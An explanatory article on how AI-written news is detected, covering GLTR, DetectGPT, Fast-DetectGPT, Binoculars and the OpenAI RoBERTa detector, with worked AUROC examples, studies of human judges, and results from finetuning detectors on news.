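# Detecting AI-generated news articles: zero-shot detectors and finetuning on news

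## What does it mean to detect AI-written news, and how is a detector scored?

Detecting AI-generated news means deciding, from an article's text alone, whether a person or a language model wrote it. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next; ChatGPT runs on one. The model that wrote a given text is its generator. A detector is a program that scores how likely a text is to be machine-written.

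A detector judges whether AI wrote an article, not whether the article is true. The Washington Post, for example, has used an automated system called Heliograf to write up local sports results and governors' races, and those stories are not fake news. Detection also differs from watermarking, in which the company behind a generator plants a hidden statistical mark in all the text the generator writes. Watermarking needs the company's cooperation, while a detector uses only the article itself.

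Much of the interest in news comes from worry about cheap misinformation. In *J-Guard*, Kumarage, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023) cite the misinformation tracker NewsGuard, which counted 49 news sites that appeared to rely on AI-generated text. They tested several existing detectors on articles from six generators. Without further training, the detectors did poorly or unevenly, but one improved sharply after the researchers trained it on news.

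### How a language model writes an article

Kumarage and colleagues gave ChatGPT the headlines of about 9,000 CNN and Washington Post stories and asked it to write a news article for each. Like other language models, ChatGPT writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses the request, the headline and the text written so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

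Suppose an article so far ends with "The council voted on", and only four tokens have any chance of coming next: "Tuesday" with probability 0.4, "Monday" with 0.3, "Thursday" with 0.2 and "whether" with 0.1. If the next token is "Monday", its probability is 0.3 and its rank is 2, because one other token was more likely. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are across the whole list. Its formula is −Σ *p* log *p*, which gives about 1.85 bits here (with logarithms to base 2). Four equally likely tokens would give 2 bits, and a single certain token would give 0. Detectors mostly work with the logarithm of a probability, the log-probability, because the probability of a whole article is a product of hundreds of small numbers and logarithms turn that product into a sum.

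The program usually adjusts the probabilities before it picks a token. A setting called temperature makes the probabilities less or more even. Kumarage and colleagues set it to 0.5, which squares every probability and rescales the results, so "Tuesday" rises from 0.4 to 0.53 and "whether" drops from 0.1 to 0.03. Other settings discard all but, say, the 40 likeliest tokens. Text made this way reads fluently but favors the likeliest tokens.

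That lean can be measured in the text. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) compared machine-written articles with New York Times stories, children's books and scientific abstracts. The human texts used words outside the top 100 predictions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, 2.41 times as often as the machine texts did. This makes sense for news in particular, because reporters write down the actual surnames and street addresses, however improbable they are.

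Computing these numbers for a suspicious article requires a language model, but it need not be the one that may have generated the text. The person checking usually has to use a different model because they rarely know which generator to suspect. Gehrmann and colleagues used a small version of GPT-2 to examine text from a version more than ten times its size and still found the pattern.

### Three things called "zero-shot", and finetuning

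In machine learning, "zero-shot" means roughly "without any examples of the task". People writing about AI detection use it in at least three different senses, and a reader who confuses them will misread the results on news.

One kind of detector is a statistic that needs no training, so nobody has to collect human-written and machine-written articles first. GLTR and DetectGPT, a 2023 method, both run the article through a scoring model and compute a score from the resulting probabilities. The term "zero-shot detector" fits this kind best.

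Another is a classifier already trained on other data and used unchanged, for which "off-the-shelf detector" is a clearer name. The most important example here is the OpenAI detector. In 2019 OpenAI trained RoBERTa, a language model built to analyse text rather than write it, to tell GPT-2's output from human writing. (OpenAI's 2023 classifier is a separate tool.) Kumarage and colleagues ran the 2019 detector on news without changing it and grouped it with GLTR and DetectGPT as "off-the-shelf zero-shot methods". It was zero-shot in the sense that it had no training on their news task. But it had been trained on many labelled examples of machine text, all from one family of generators, so its mistakes on news may have quite different causes from GLTR's.

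Another way to detect AI-written text is to ask a chatbot. Tang, Chuang and Hu (2023), in *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Texts*, describe a Texas A&M University instructor who pasted students' assignments into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, tested this more carefully by prompting OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether a human or a machine wrote an article. "Zero-shot" here means that the prompt gave no guidance on what to look for. GPT-4o caught all 30 articles that GPT-4o itself had written and wrongly flagged 3 of the 30 human ones. It caught only 2 of 30 when a stronger model, o1-Pro, had written the articles and "humanized" them, meaning it had worded them to escape detection.

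Finetuning, unlike all of these, means taking a model that has already been trained and training it further on a smaller set of labelled examples for one task. To finetune a detector, the training program feeds the classifier an article, compares its output (a number between 0 and 1) with the right answer, and adjusts the classifier's internal weights slightly to reduce the error. It does this for thousands of articles, often several times over. The OpenAI detector that Kumarage and colleagues finetuned was trained in three rounds, first on ordinary text, then on GPT-2's output, and then on human and machine news. They used 70% of the news articles for training, 20% for testing, and 10% to decide when to stop training. They call the labelled examples used in the last round "task-specific supervision".

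Finetuning a detector requires labelled examples, including articles from the generator in question, but Tang and colleagues cite work in which a few hundred labelled texts from the right field were enough for robust performance. GLTR and DetectGPT can be run on any article without gathering examples first, which is most of their appeal.

### Why news is a case of its own

Many newsrooms deliberately write in a uniform style. They follow the Associated Press Stylebook or a house version of it, put the most important fact first, keep the opening short, and write dates and numbers in a fixed way. AP style usually leaves out the Oxford comma (the one before "and" in a list). Kumarage and colleagues found that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, differed visibly from CNN and the Washington Post in the length of its openings and its use of that comma.

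House style could help or hurt a detector. A detector built for general text may have had little exposure to edited, formulaic prose and may mistake it for machine writing. A detector trained on news can learn that consistent style, and Kumarage and colleagues suspect this makes AI-generated text easier to detect in news than in text generally. They expect worse results on articles from outside professional journalism, where nobody enforces a stylebook.

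They worry that a platform will remove genuine reporting because a program flagged it, and they advise against using their own detector without a person making the final decision. This concern about false alarms is reasonable, but their main results do not measure false alarms directly, for a reason explained below with AUROC.

Individual writers already face this harm. *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on Jonathan Alpert, a psychotherapist whose opinion essay ran in the New York Times in November 2026. Readers posted results from Pangram, a commercial detector, that attributed more than 70% of the essay to AI. Alpert denies using AI and says the essay went through several rounds of revision with the paper's editors. Nobody has settled who is right. Alpert complained that such accusations are easy to make and hard to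 answer, which is true whether or not he used AI. Editing makes them even harder to answer, because some of the printed words may not be the writer's own.

Some tools in circulation are not serious detectors. The Star's *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanise' scam* (2026) reports that fact-checkers at the news agency AFP ran a human-written report on the US-Iran war through the site JustDone AI. The site rated the report "88% AI content" and offered to remove the traces of AI for a fee. In Hungary, pro-government influencers used screenshots from the same site to claim that AI had written an opposition campaign document.

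### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

A detector gives each article a score, and someone chooses a threshold and flags every article above it as machine-written. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of machine-written articles that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-written articles that it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that flags every article has a perfect TPR but also an FPR of 100%.

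Suppose a detector gives three machine-written articles scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three human-written ones 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, it catches two of the three machine articles (TPR 67%) and wrongly flags one of the three human ones (FPR 33%). An editor who cannot accept any false accusations could raise the threshold to 0.85. The FPR would fall to zero, but the detector would catch only one of the three machine articles.

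Real detectors show the same trade. Russell and colleagues tested Binoculars, an open-source zero-shot detector, at two thresholds, one meant to get the most verdicts right overall and one meant to keep false flags rare. On articles that GPT-4o had written and then paraphrased, the first setting gave a TPR of 60% with an FPR of 6.7%. The cautious setting gave an FPR of zero and a TPR of 13%. It was the same program with the same scores. (Each FPR rests on 30 human articles, so a single wrong flag moves it by more than three points, and a zero there is weak evidence that the true rate is below 1%.)

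Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen machine-written article scores higher than a randomly chosen human-written one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

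With six articles one can work it out by hand, by pairing every machine article with every human one. There are nine pairs. The machine article with 0.9 beats all three human articles. The one with 0.7 loses to 0.8 but beats 0.3 and 0.2, and the one with 0.4 does the same. That makes 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 wins out of 9, an AUROC of 0.78. (A tie would count as half a win.)

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector ranks human articles as more machine-like than machine articles more often than not. In the tests by Kumarage and colleagues, GLTR scored 0.454 on GPT-3's articles, so in about 55% of pairs of one human and one machine article, the human one looked more machine-like. Reversing GLTR's verdicts would raise its score only to 0.546, which is hardly better than chance. Reversal would work well for a detector with an AUROC of 0.1, which separates the two groups well but has the sign wrong. However,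 finding out whether to reverse the verdicts requires labelled articles, which a zero-shot detector is supposed to do without.

AUROC averages over every threshold, including ones that would flag half of all genuine articles, so two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at an FPR of 1%. The *J-Guard* scores are AUROCs, so they don't show how many genuine articles each detector would flag. AUROC also doesn't give the chance that a flagged article is machine-written, which depends on how common machine-written articles are.

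### How well people do

An attentive reader is the obvious alternative to a detector. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it showed American readers news articles of about 200 words, some real and some written by the model. The readers judged correctly about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 86% of the time when the AI-written articles came from a deliberately bad model, so they were paying attention.

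More recent work mostly agrees. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news fragments from 1,054 people and found no reliable difference between their ratings of human and machine text. I would treat this result with caution because about 98% of the fragments were machine-written, which leaves perhaps fifty judgments of human text, and the newest generator was GPT-4o, from 2024. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) is a broader systematic review of 30 studies on several kinds of AI content. Seventeen of the studies reported no confidence that people beat chance, and the others reported accuracies from 54% to 78%.

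Readers who often use AI for writing can do much better, however. Russell and colleagues paid nine people to judge articles from eight American publications, including the Associated Press and the New York Times, alongside AI-written articles with the same headlines. The four who seldom or never wrote with AI had a TPR of 57% and an FPR of about 52%, which is close to guessing, yet they were confident in their answers. The five who frequently wrote with AI had a TPR of 93% and an FPR of about 4%, and their majority vote was wrong on 1 of 300 articles. They noticed words that AI overuses, such as "crucial" and "testament", and that human reporters keep writing "says" where a model tends to use "notes" or "explains". Five people is a tiny sample, and the researchers recruited four of them because their habits matched those of an early top scorer, but the results show that some experienced readers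 can detect AI-written news.

A program can supply some of that experience. Gehrmann and colleagues gave 35 students a mix of New York Times, Heliograf and GPT-2 passages and 90 seconds to pick out the real ones. Without help, the students were right 54% of the time, and they trusted Heliograf's passages more often than GPT-2's. They were right 72% of the time after a brief tutorial and with each word coloured by its rank in a scoring model's predictions.

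## How do GLTR, DetectGPT and the OpenAI detector reach a verdict?

GLTR and DetectGPT each use a formula chosen by their designers to turn a scoring model's probabilities into a single score. The OpenAI detector also gives a single score, but it learned how to compute that score from labelled examples.

### GLTR: averages over a single reading

GLTR, short for Giant Language model Test Room, coloured the words for the students in the experiment by Gehrmann and colleagues. It runs a text through a scoring model, either the smallest GPT-2 or BERT, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. GLTR colours a word green if it was among the model's 10 most likely predictions, yellow if it was in the top 100, red if it was in the top 1,000 and purple otherwise. A GPT-2 story about a herd of unicorns was mostly green and yellow, with no purple, while a New York Times article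 had far more red and purple.

A person still has to look at the colours and decide. To automate this, researchers reduce the text to one number. Gehrmann and colleagues proposed three tests for each word: its probability, its rank, and the entropy of the model's prediction at that point. In their news study, Kumarage and colleagues averaged each of these over the article and added a fourth score, the logarithm of the rank.

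A scoring model might give the four tokens of a passage probabilities of 0.4, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, with ranks of 1, 1, 2 and 1. The average log-probability is then −0.83 (using natural logarithms, as in all the examples below), the average rank is 1.25 and the average log-rank is 0.17. If a reporter's version has an unusual surname as the second token, with a probability of 0.00001 and a rank of 6,000, and the other three tokens keep their values, the average log-probability drops to −3.58. The average rank rises to 1,501 and the average log-rank to 2.35. Under GLTR's assumptions, all three changes suggest a human author.

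Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, measured how well each average works on news. They took 500 articles from XSum, a public collection of news stories, and had five generators continue the first 30 tokens of each. The generators ranged from GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters (internal weights), to GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion. Each generator was also the scoring model for its own articles, which is the easiest case for a detector.

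| Score, averaged over the text | Points to a machine when it is | Average AUROC on news in the tests by Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | high (close to 0) | 0.83 |
| Rank | low | 0.76 |
| Log-rank | low | 0.87 |
| Entropy | low in GLTR's hypothesis, high in these tests | 0.57 |

Log-rank probably works better than rank because one rare word, such as a surname, can dominate an article's average rank, and taking the logarithm reduces that word's effect.

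Unlike the other scores, entropy depends only on the words that came before a position, not on the word the author actually wrote there. Gehrmann and colleagues reasoned that machine text is familiar to a language model, so the model's next predictions should be more confident and entropy should be lower. Mitchell and colleagues found the opposite more often than not, so they counted high entropy as the sign of a machine. That gave 0.57 on news but only 0.38 on short stories, where the original direction would have done better. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) kept Mitchell's convention and got 0.33 on news written by ChatGPT, where low entropy was again the better clue. The right direction changes with the generator and the kind of text, and there is no way to tell which to use without labelled examples. Kumarage and colleagues counted low entropy as the sign of a machine,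 and the figure they report for GLTR is the average performance of the four scores.

Gehrmann and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.87 using logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns one weight for each input. The inputs were the shares of a text's words that fell in each of the four colour bands. They trained the classifier on labelled texts from four sources and tested it on two others, with 50 texts per source. It learned to treat words outside the top 100 as strong evidence of a human writer (an odds ratio of 5.32) and top-ranked words as strong evidence of a machine (0.09). The original paper's best result therefore used labels, though not many. With the average probability alone, the AUROC was 0.71 and varied widely depending on which sources they held out for testing.

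### DetectGPT: comparing an article with rewrites of itself

Average log-probability depends on an article's subject as well as on who wrote it. An article full of rare place names scores low and a routine weather report scores high, whoever wrote them. DetectGPT therefore compares an article with slightly reworded versions of itself instead of with other articles.

Mitchell and colleagues hypothesize that a model's text sits near a local peak of that model's own probabilities, so changing a few words usually lowers the log-probability. Human authors don't choose words by those probabilities, so a small change to human text may raise or lower the log-probability.

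The procedure has four steps:

1. Hide randomly chosen two-word spans until 15% of the article's words are missing.
2. Have T5, a general-purpose model that can fill gaps in text, write something plausible into each gap. Repeat both steps to get about 100 different rewrites.
3. Run the original and every rewrite through the scoring model and record each one's total log-probability.
4. Subtract the rewrites' average from the original's log-probability, divide by the rewrites' standard deviation, and flag the article if the result exceeds a threshold.

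In symbols, with *x* for the article, *x*₁ to *x*ₖ for its rewrites and *p* for the scoring model, the gap is

*d* = log *p*(*x*) − *μ*, where *μ* = (1/*k*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ)

Mitchell and colleagues call this the perturbation discrepancy. The normalised score is *d*/*σ*, with

*σ*² = (1/(*k* − 1)) Σ (log *p*(*x*ᵢ) − *μ*)²

(The pseudocode in the paper prints the square root of *σ* under the line, but the text describes a division by the standard deviation.)

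In an example with four rewrites instead of a hundred, a machine-written article has a log-probability of −120, and its rewrites have −128, −131, −127 and −130. The rewrites average −129, so the gap is 9. They differ from their average by 1, −2, 2 and −1. The squares of these differences add up to 10, and dividing by 3 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 1.83. The normalised score is 9/1.83, or about 4.9.

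A human-written article has a log-probability of −150, and its rewrites get −149, −153, −150 and −152. Their average is −151, so the gap is 1. The standard deviation is again 1.83, which gives a score of about 0.55. One rewrite was more probable than the original and another was equally probable, which rarely happens when the original is at a probability peak.

Raw log-probabilities would also have separated the two articles in this example. But if the machine had written about a more obscure subject, its article might have scored −160 and the rewrites −168, −171, −167 and −170. The machine's article would then look more human than the reporter's by raw log-probability, though its DetectGPT score would still be 4.9.

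The division matters because the same gap means less when the rewrites' log-probabilities vary widely. A gap of 9 is large if rewording normally changes the log-probability by 2, but small if the usual change is 20. Mitchell and colleagues say that the division typically adds only about 0.02 to the AUROC.

#### Why they call it curvature

The paper's full title refers to "probability curvature" because DetectGPT's gap is related to a second derivative. For a function *f* of one variable, *f*(*x* + 1) + *f*(*x* − 1) − 2*f*(*x*) approximates the second derivative. It is negative at the top of a hill, where both neighbours are lower than the middle. Halving it and reversing the sign gives *f*(*x*) minus the average of the two neighbours, which has the same form as DetectGPT's gap.

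With many variables, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian, and its trace (the sum of its diagonal) adds up the curvature in every direction. A standard result, Hutchinson's estimator, recovers the trace by averaging over random directions. With *f* as the log-probability and **z** as a random step, this gives

*f*(*x*) − average of *f*(*x* + **z**) ≈ −½ · trace of the Hessian

A large positive gap therefore means that the log-probability bends downward around the article. Because words don't vary continuously, Mitchell and colleagues treat each T5 rewrite as a small random step in a space of meanings. Two of their experiments fit this reading. Filling the blanks with random words worked poorly, since nonsense makes almost any text less probable, and larger T5 models worked better than smaller ones.

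#### What its makers reported

On the XSum news articles, DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.97 across the five generators, against 0.87 for log-rank, the best of the older scores. On news articles by GPT-NeoX, the largest of the five, DetectGPT reached 0.95, against 0.81 for the best older score, a result Mitchell and colleagues report in their abstract. When T5 replaced nearly a quarter of the machine text to imitate a human editor, DetectGPT's AUROC stayed above 0.8.

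These figures depend on scoring text with the same model that generated it, which is called the white-box setting. A newsroom checking an anonymous submission isn't in that setting. When Mitchell and colleagues used one model to score another's text, performance fell. Bao and colleagues measured the drop on news articles generated by GPT-NeoX. When they reran DetectGPT, its AUROC was 0.94 with GPT-NeoX as the scoring model and 0.87 with GPT-Neo, a smaller model from the same research group. Kumarage and colleagues also had to use a substitute scoring model, and they generated the rewrites with T5-base, a much smaller T5 than the ones Mitchell and colleagues used.

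DetectGPT's other drawback is that it takes a lot of computation. A verdict on one article requires a hundred rewrites and a hundred and one passes through the scoring model. When Bao and colleagues timed it on XSum articles from the five generators, it took about 22 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

### The OpenAI detector: a classifier trained on GPT-2

The OpenAI detector computes no ranks, entropies or rewrites. Its main part is RoBERTa, which takes in up to about 510 tokens at once and converts each token into a long list of numbers that reflects the words on both sides of it. RoBERTa also produces such a list for a special marker at the start of the text, and this one serves as a summary of the whole passage. On top sits a classification layer, which multiplies the summary by a set of learned weights and outputs two numbers, one for "human" and one for "machine". A standard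 formula turns them into a probability:

P(machine) = e^*m* / (e^*m* + e^*h*)

If *m* is 2 and *h* is −1, the detector puts the probability that a machine wrote the text at 0.95. This number depends on hundreds of millions of weights learned in training, so it can't be explained simply in terms of the article's words, as a rank or a gap can.

Kumarage and colleagues describe the OpenAI detector's training set as 250,000 human-written documents and 500,000 GPT-2 outputs. The human documents come from WebText, the collection of web pages OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The counts match the dataset OpenAI published for detection research, which has 500,000 generated texts for each of the four sizes of GPT-2. Half were generated with no restriction on the choice of tokens, and half by choosing only among the 40 likeliest tokens at each step. The generated text used to train the released detector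 came from the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

#### Why it is not strictly zero-shot

OpenAI classified its RoBERTa detector as "fine-tuning based detection", not zero-shot. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on GPT-2, sorts automated detectors into three groups. "Simple classifiers" learn from scratch, "zero-shot detection" uses a generative model's probabilities with no further training, and "fine-tuning based detection" trains an existing language model on the task. The report's zero-shot example was a threshold on a text's total probability under GPT-2, which is similar to GLTR's log-probability score.

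On GPT-2 text sampled from only the 40 most likely tokens at each step, the zero-shot threshold was right 83% to 85% of the time. A logistic regression based on little more than counts of words and word pairs was right at least 93% of the time on the same kind of text. The RoBERTa detector was right about 95% of the time on text from the largest GPT-2 model, including text sampled with looser limits on token choice, which is harder to detect.

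A detector trained on labelled examples also depends on what those examples looked like. Solaiman and colleagues trained RoBERTa on text that the largest GPT-2 had written with the 40-token restriction. The detector was right 99% of the time on new text of the same kind. When the same GPT-2 wrote without the restriction and nothing else changed, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

They then tried training on texts from nucleus sampling, which picks each token from the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, here between 80% and 100%. A detector trained on nucleus samples from the largest GPT-2 was at least 94% accurate on all four model sizes and all three sampling methods. So a trained detector can generalise well, but how well depends on how its makers collected the training examples. All of these tests compared GPT-2 text with human-written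 text from WebText.

Solaiman and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with text length. It passed 90% at around 100 tokens, or about 70 English words, which is shorter than almost any news article.

In its announcement, OpenAI said that 95% accuracy was not enough to use the detector alone. It recommended combining the detector with human judgment, public education and metadata, such as which account posted a text and how quickly.

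Mitchell and colleagues later compared the OpenAI detector with DetectGPT on text from GPT-3, which OpenAI had not used to train the detector. The larger version of the OpenAI detector did better on news, with an AUROC of 0.92 against DetectGPT's 0.84, and slightly better on short stories (0.91 against 0.87). It did worse on answers to biomedical questions (0.71 against 0.84) and failed altogether on German text from other generators. English news and stories probably resemble WebText more closely than medical or German text does, which would explain the pattern.

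### Fast-DetectGPT: the same comparison in one pass

Most of DetectGPT's computation goes into reprocessing the article after T5 changes it. When T5 changes a word near the start, the context for every later word changes too, so the scoring model has to process the whole text again. Bao and colleagues keep the context fixed. At each position, they compare the token the author wrote with the other tokens the model could have produced there. The scoring model processes the article only once, because its predictions at each position already include the probabilities of all the alternatives.

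The score has the same shape as DetectGPT's:

(log *p*(*x*) − *μ*) / *σ*

*μ* and *σ* are now the mean and standard deviation of the article's log-probability when every token is redrawn at random in its original context. Bao and colleagues first estimated them from 10,000 random draws, then showed that a formula gives them exactly. *μ* is the sum of *q* log *p* over every position and every token in the vocabulary, where *p* is the probability the scoring model gives the token and *q* is the probability a sampling model gives it. The sampling model may be the scoring model itself or a different one. To get the variance *σ*², the formula takes the average of (log *p*)² at each position, weighted by *q*, subtracts the square of the average of log *p*, and adds up the results.

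In the council example from the previous section, "Tuesday" had a probability of 0.4, "Monday" 0.3, "Thursday" 0.2 and "whether" 0.1. If the same model samples and scores, the mean log-probability is −1.28 and the standard deviation is 0.43. "Tuesday" has a log-probability of −0.92, which is 0.9 standard deviations above the mean, and "whether" has a log-probability of −2.30, which is 2.4 below it.

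A writer who picked tokens with exactly the model's probabilities would average zero. A positive score therefore means that the writer favoured likely tokens more than the model does, as generators do at low temperatures. At the temperature of 0.5 that Kumarage and colleagues used for ChatGPT, the generator's tokens in this example would score 0.14 above the mean on average. That is a tiny difference for one token, but the total grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. After 100 such tokens, the average score would be about 3.3. Bao and colleagues found scores of around 3 for machine text and close to 0 for human text.

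The formula also explains the confusing behaviour of entropy. When one model does both jobs, −*μ* is the entropy summed over the article, so the top of the fraction is log-probability plus entropy, two of GLTR's tests added together. A word with a probability of 0.1 is surprising where the model put nearly all the remaining probability on one other word, but ordinary where there were dozens of reasonable options. You can't tell these cases apart from log-probability or entropy alone. Bao and colleagues say they hadn't expected such a simple sum to work so well.

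Fast-DetectGPT did in 233 seconds what took DetectGPT 22 hours, a speedup of about 340 times. It was also more accurate, with an average AUROC of 0.989 over news, Wikipedia passages and stories, compared with 0.955 for DetectGPT, when each generator scored its own text.

The more useful test is on generators whose probabilities the person checking cannot see. Bao and colleagues used GPT-Neo to score news articles by three OpenAI models, with 150 machine-written articles for each, and ran the OpenAI detector on the same articles:

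| AUROC on news, from Bao and colleagues | GPT-3 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| DetectGPT | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| OpenAI detector (larger version) | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The OpenAI detector gets worse with each newer generator, as expected of a classifier trained on GPT-2. DetectGPT, which was presented as the way around that problem, does even worse on GPT-4, where it is barely better than guessing. On both ChatGPT and GPT-4, it does worse than average log-probability, the simpler method it was meant to replace.

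Fast-DetectGPT detects ChatGPT's articles more easily than those of the older GPT-3. Bao and colleagues suspect this is because the extra training that makes a model follow instructions and please its users may push it further towards high-probability words. In their tests, the commercial detector GPTZero scored higher than Fast-DetectGPT on news articles from ChatGPT (0.995) and GPT-4 (0.98), but it scored 0.49 on those from GPT-3.

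Fast-DetectGPT needs the scoring model's probability for every token in the vocabulary, but companies that sell access to their models usually reveal only a few of the highest probabilities. *Glimpse* (2024) estimates the missing ones, so Fast-DetectGPT can use a stronger commercial model for scoring.

### Binoculars: how surprising should this text be?

Gehrmann and colleagues warned in 2019 that a hidden prompt could mislead GLTR, because a generator's choices look different to someone who can't see the prompt. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The reply is predictable given the request, but "capybara" and "astrophysicist" in one passage are very surprising without it, so a detector that treats surprising text as human misclassifies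 the reply. News has the same difficulty, since the person checking an article doesn't have the prompt and real events are often just as unexpected.

Their solution is to divide how surprising the text is by how surprising a language model's own choices would be in the same places. The top of the fraction is the log-perplexity, which is just the average log-probability with the sign reversed. The bottom is the cross-perplexity, the average surprise that the scoring model would register if a second, closely related model picked every token:

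*B* = log-perplexity / cross-perplexity

For its main results, Binoculars uses Falcon-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, as the scoring model and Falcon-7B, the version not trained to follow instructions, as the second model. The cross-perplexity is then the same quantity as Fast-DetectGPT's *μ*, averaged per token and with the sign reversed. Fast-DetectGPT subtracts this quantity, whereas Binoculars divides by it.

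Suppose the second model gives the four tokens for the council sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1. Weighted by these probabilities, the scoring model's surprise averages 1.23. The ratio is 0.92/1.23, or 0.74, if the article continues with "Tuesday", and 2.30/1.23, or 1.87, if it continues with "whether". For a whole article, the program averages the top and bottom of the ratio over all tokens before dividing. A ratio below the threshold, which Hans and colleagues set at 0.901, points to a machine.

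The capybara passage had a log-perplexity of 2.20, above the average for human text, but a Binoculars score of 0.73, well inside the machine range. DetectGPT scored it 0.14, just under its threshold of 0.17, and so classified it as human.

Hans and colleagues argue that false accusations do the most harm, so they also use a stricter test than the AUROC, measuring how much machine text a detector catches when it wrongly flags only 1 human text in 10,000. On collections of news, creative writing and student essays, Binoculars caught more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts at that rate without any training on ChatGPT's output. In a separate set of responses to instructions, it caught 92% of GPT-3's texts and about 90% of GPT-4's. It still depends on labelled text for its threshold of 0.901, which comes from reference datasets with known authorship.

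Binoculars can mistake famous human-written texts for machine output. The US Constitution scores 0.76, well inside the machine range, and two of the ten other famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried were also misclassified. The score measures, in effect, how easily a similar language model could have produced the text, and models have seen these texts so often in training that they can predict nearly every word. A news story that quotes a famous speech at length might get a lower, more machine-like score for the same reason.

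## How much does finetuning on news change the scores?

In tests by Kumarage and colleagues, finetuning on news raised the OpenAI detector's average AUROC from 0.80 to 0.96. Given one human article and one machine article, the original detector rated the human one as more likely to be machine-written about one time in five, compared with about one time in 25 after finetuning. These averages cover six generators, and the gain varied considerably between them.

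### The articles

Five of the six sets of articles came from *TURINGBENCH* (Uchendu, Ma and colleagues, 2021). The researchers collected news stories, mostly political, from CNN, the Washington Post and several public datasets, and kept those of 200 to 500 words. They used 10,000 of the headlines as prompts for 19 generators. Each human story has machine-written counterparts on the same subject, so a detector can't succeed just by learning which subjects machines write about. All the articles from one headline stayed in the same part of the data, so no story in the test set had a counterpart in the training set.

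Some of the machine articles were easy to spot because their generators repeated a word many times in a row, stretched its last letter over dozens of characters or, in a few cases, used the word "CNN" far too often. Uchendu and colleagues removed these giveaways, which left 168,612 of the 200,000 articles.

Kumarage and colleagues used the largest versions of five of the generators: GPT-2, GPT-3, Grover, CTRL and PPLM. Grover is a 2019 model built to write news articles. CTRL takes a code for the kind of text the user wants, in this case news. PPLM steers GPT-2 towards the words on a list, in this case a list about politics. The researchers reasoned that the largest version of a model writes best and is hardest to detect, so their results should also hold for the smaller ones. But when Uchendu and colleagues finetuned BERT on TuringBench, it detected text from the largest of four GPT-2 sizes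 better than text from any of the other three.

Kumarage and colleagues had ChatGPT write the sixth set from CNN and Washington Post headlines, using the same one-sentence request each time. Together, ChatGPT's articles and the human originals provided about 12,600 articles for training, 3,600 for testing and 1,800 for deciding when to stop training.

### Six training runs

Kumarage and colleagues finetuned separately for each generator, using that generator's articles and the human ones. The "finetuned OpenAI detector" in their results is therefore six detectors, one per generator.

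In each run, the training program compares the detector's probability *p* that a machine wrote an article with the right answer *y*, which is 1 for a machine and 0 for a person. The standard measure of the error is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

If the detector gives an article a 0.95 probability of being machine-written, the loss is −log 0.95, or about 0.05, when a machine wrote it and −log 0.05, or about 3.0, when a reporter did.

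Confident mistakes also change the detector the most. The slope of the loss with respect to *m*, the detector's raw output for "machine", is *p* − *y*. That is 0.95 for the reporter's article and −0.05 for the machine's, so the reporter's article pushes *m* down 19 times as hard as the machine's article pushes it up. If the unchanged detector misclassified a lot of formulaic newspaper prose as GPT-2's, those articles would dominate early training.

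The program averages the slopes over a small batch of articles and works back through the network to find how much to change each weight. The learning rate controls the size of these changes, and the researchers set it to 0.00002 for their own detector, J-Guard. Training took about an hour per generator on a data-centre graphics processor. J-Guard cuts articles off at RoBERTa's length limit, so the end of a long article doesn't affect the result.

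A classifier with hundreds of millions of weights can easily memorise 12,000 articles instead of learning anything general about them. The researchers guarded against this with early stopping, which ends training when results on a held-out set of articles stop improving.

### The scores before and after

| Generator | GLTR | DetectGPT | OpenAI detector, unchanged | OpenAI detector, finetuned | Gain from finetuning |
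|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 0.482 | 0.549 | 0.746 | 0.975 | 0.229 |
| CTRL | 0.784 | 0.806 | 0.763 | 0.969 | 0.206 |
| PPLM | 0.634 | 0.492 | 0.918 | 0.966 | 0.048 |
| GPT-2 | 0.542 | 0.505 | 0.857 | 0.980 | 0.123 |
| GPT-3 | 0.454 | 0.557 | 0.773 | 0.951 | 0.178 |
| ChatGPT | 0.728 | 0.766 | 0.756 | 0.925 | 0.169 |
| Average | 0.604 | 0.613 | 0.802 | 0.961 | 0.159 |

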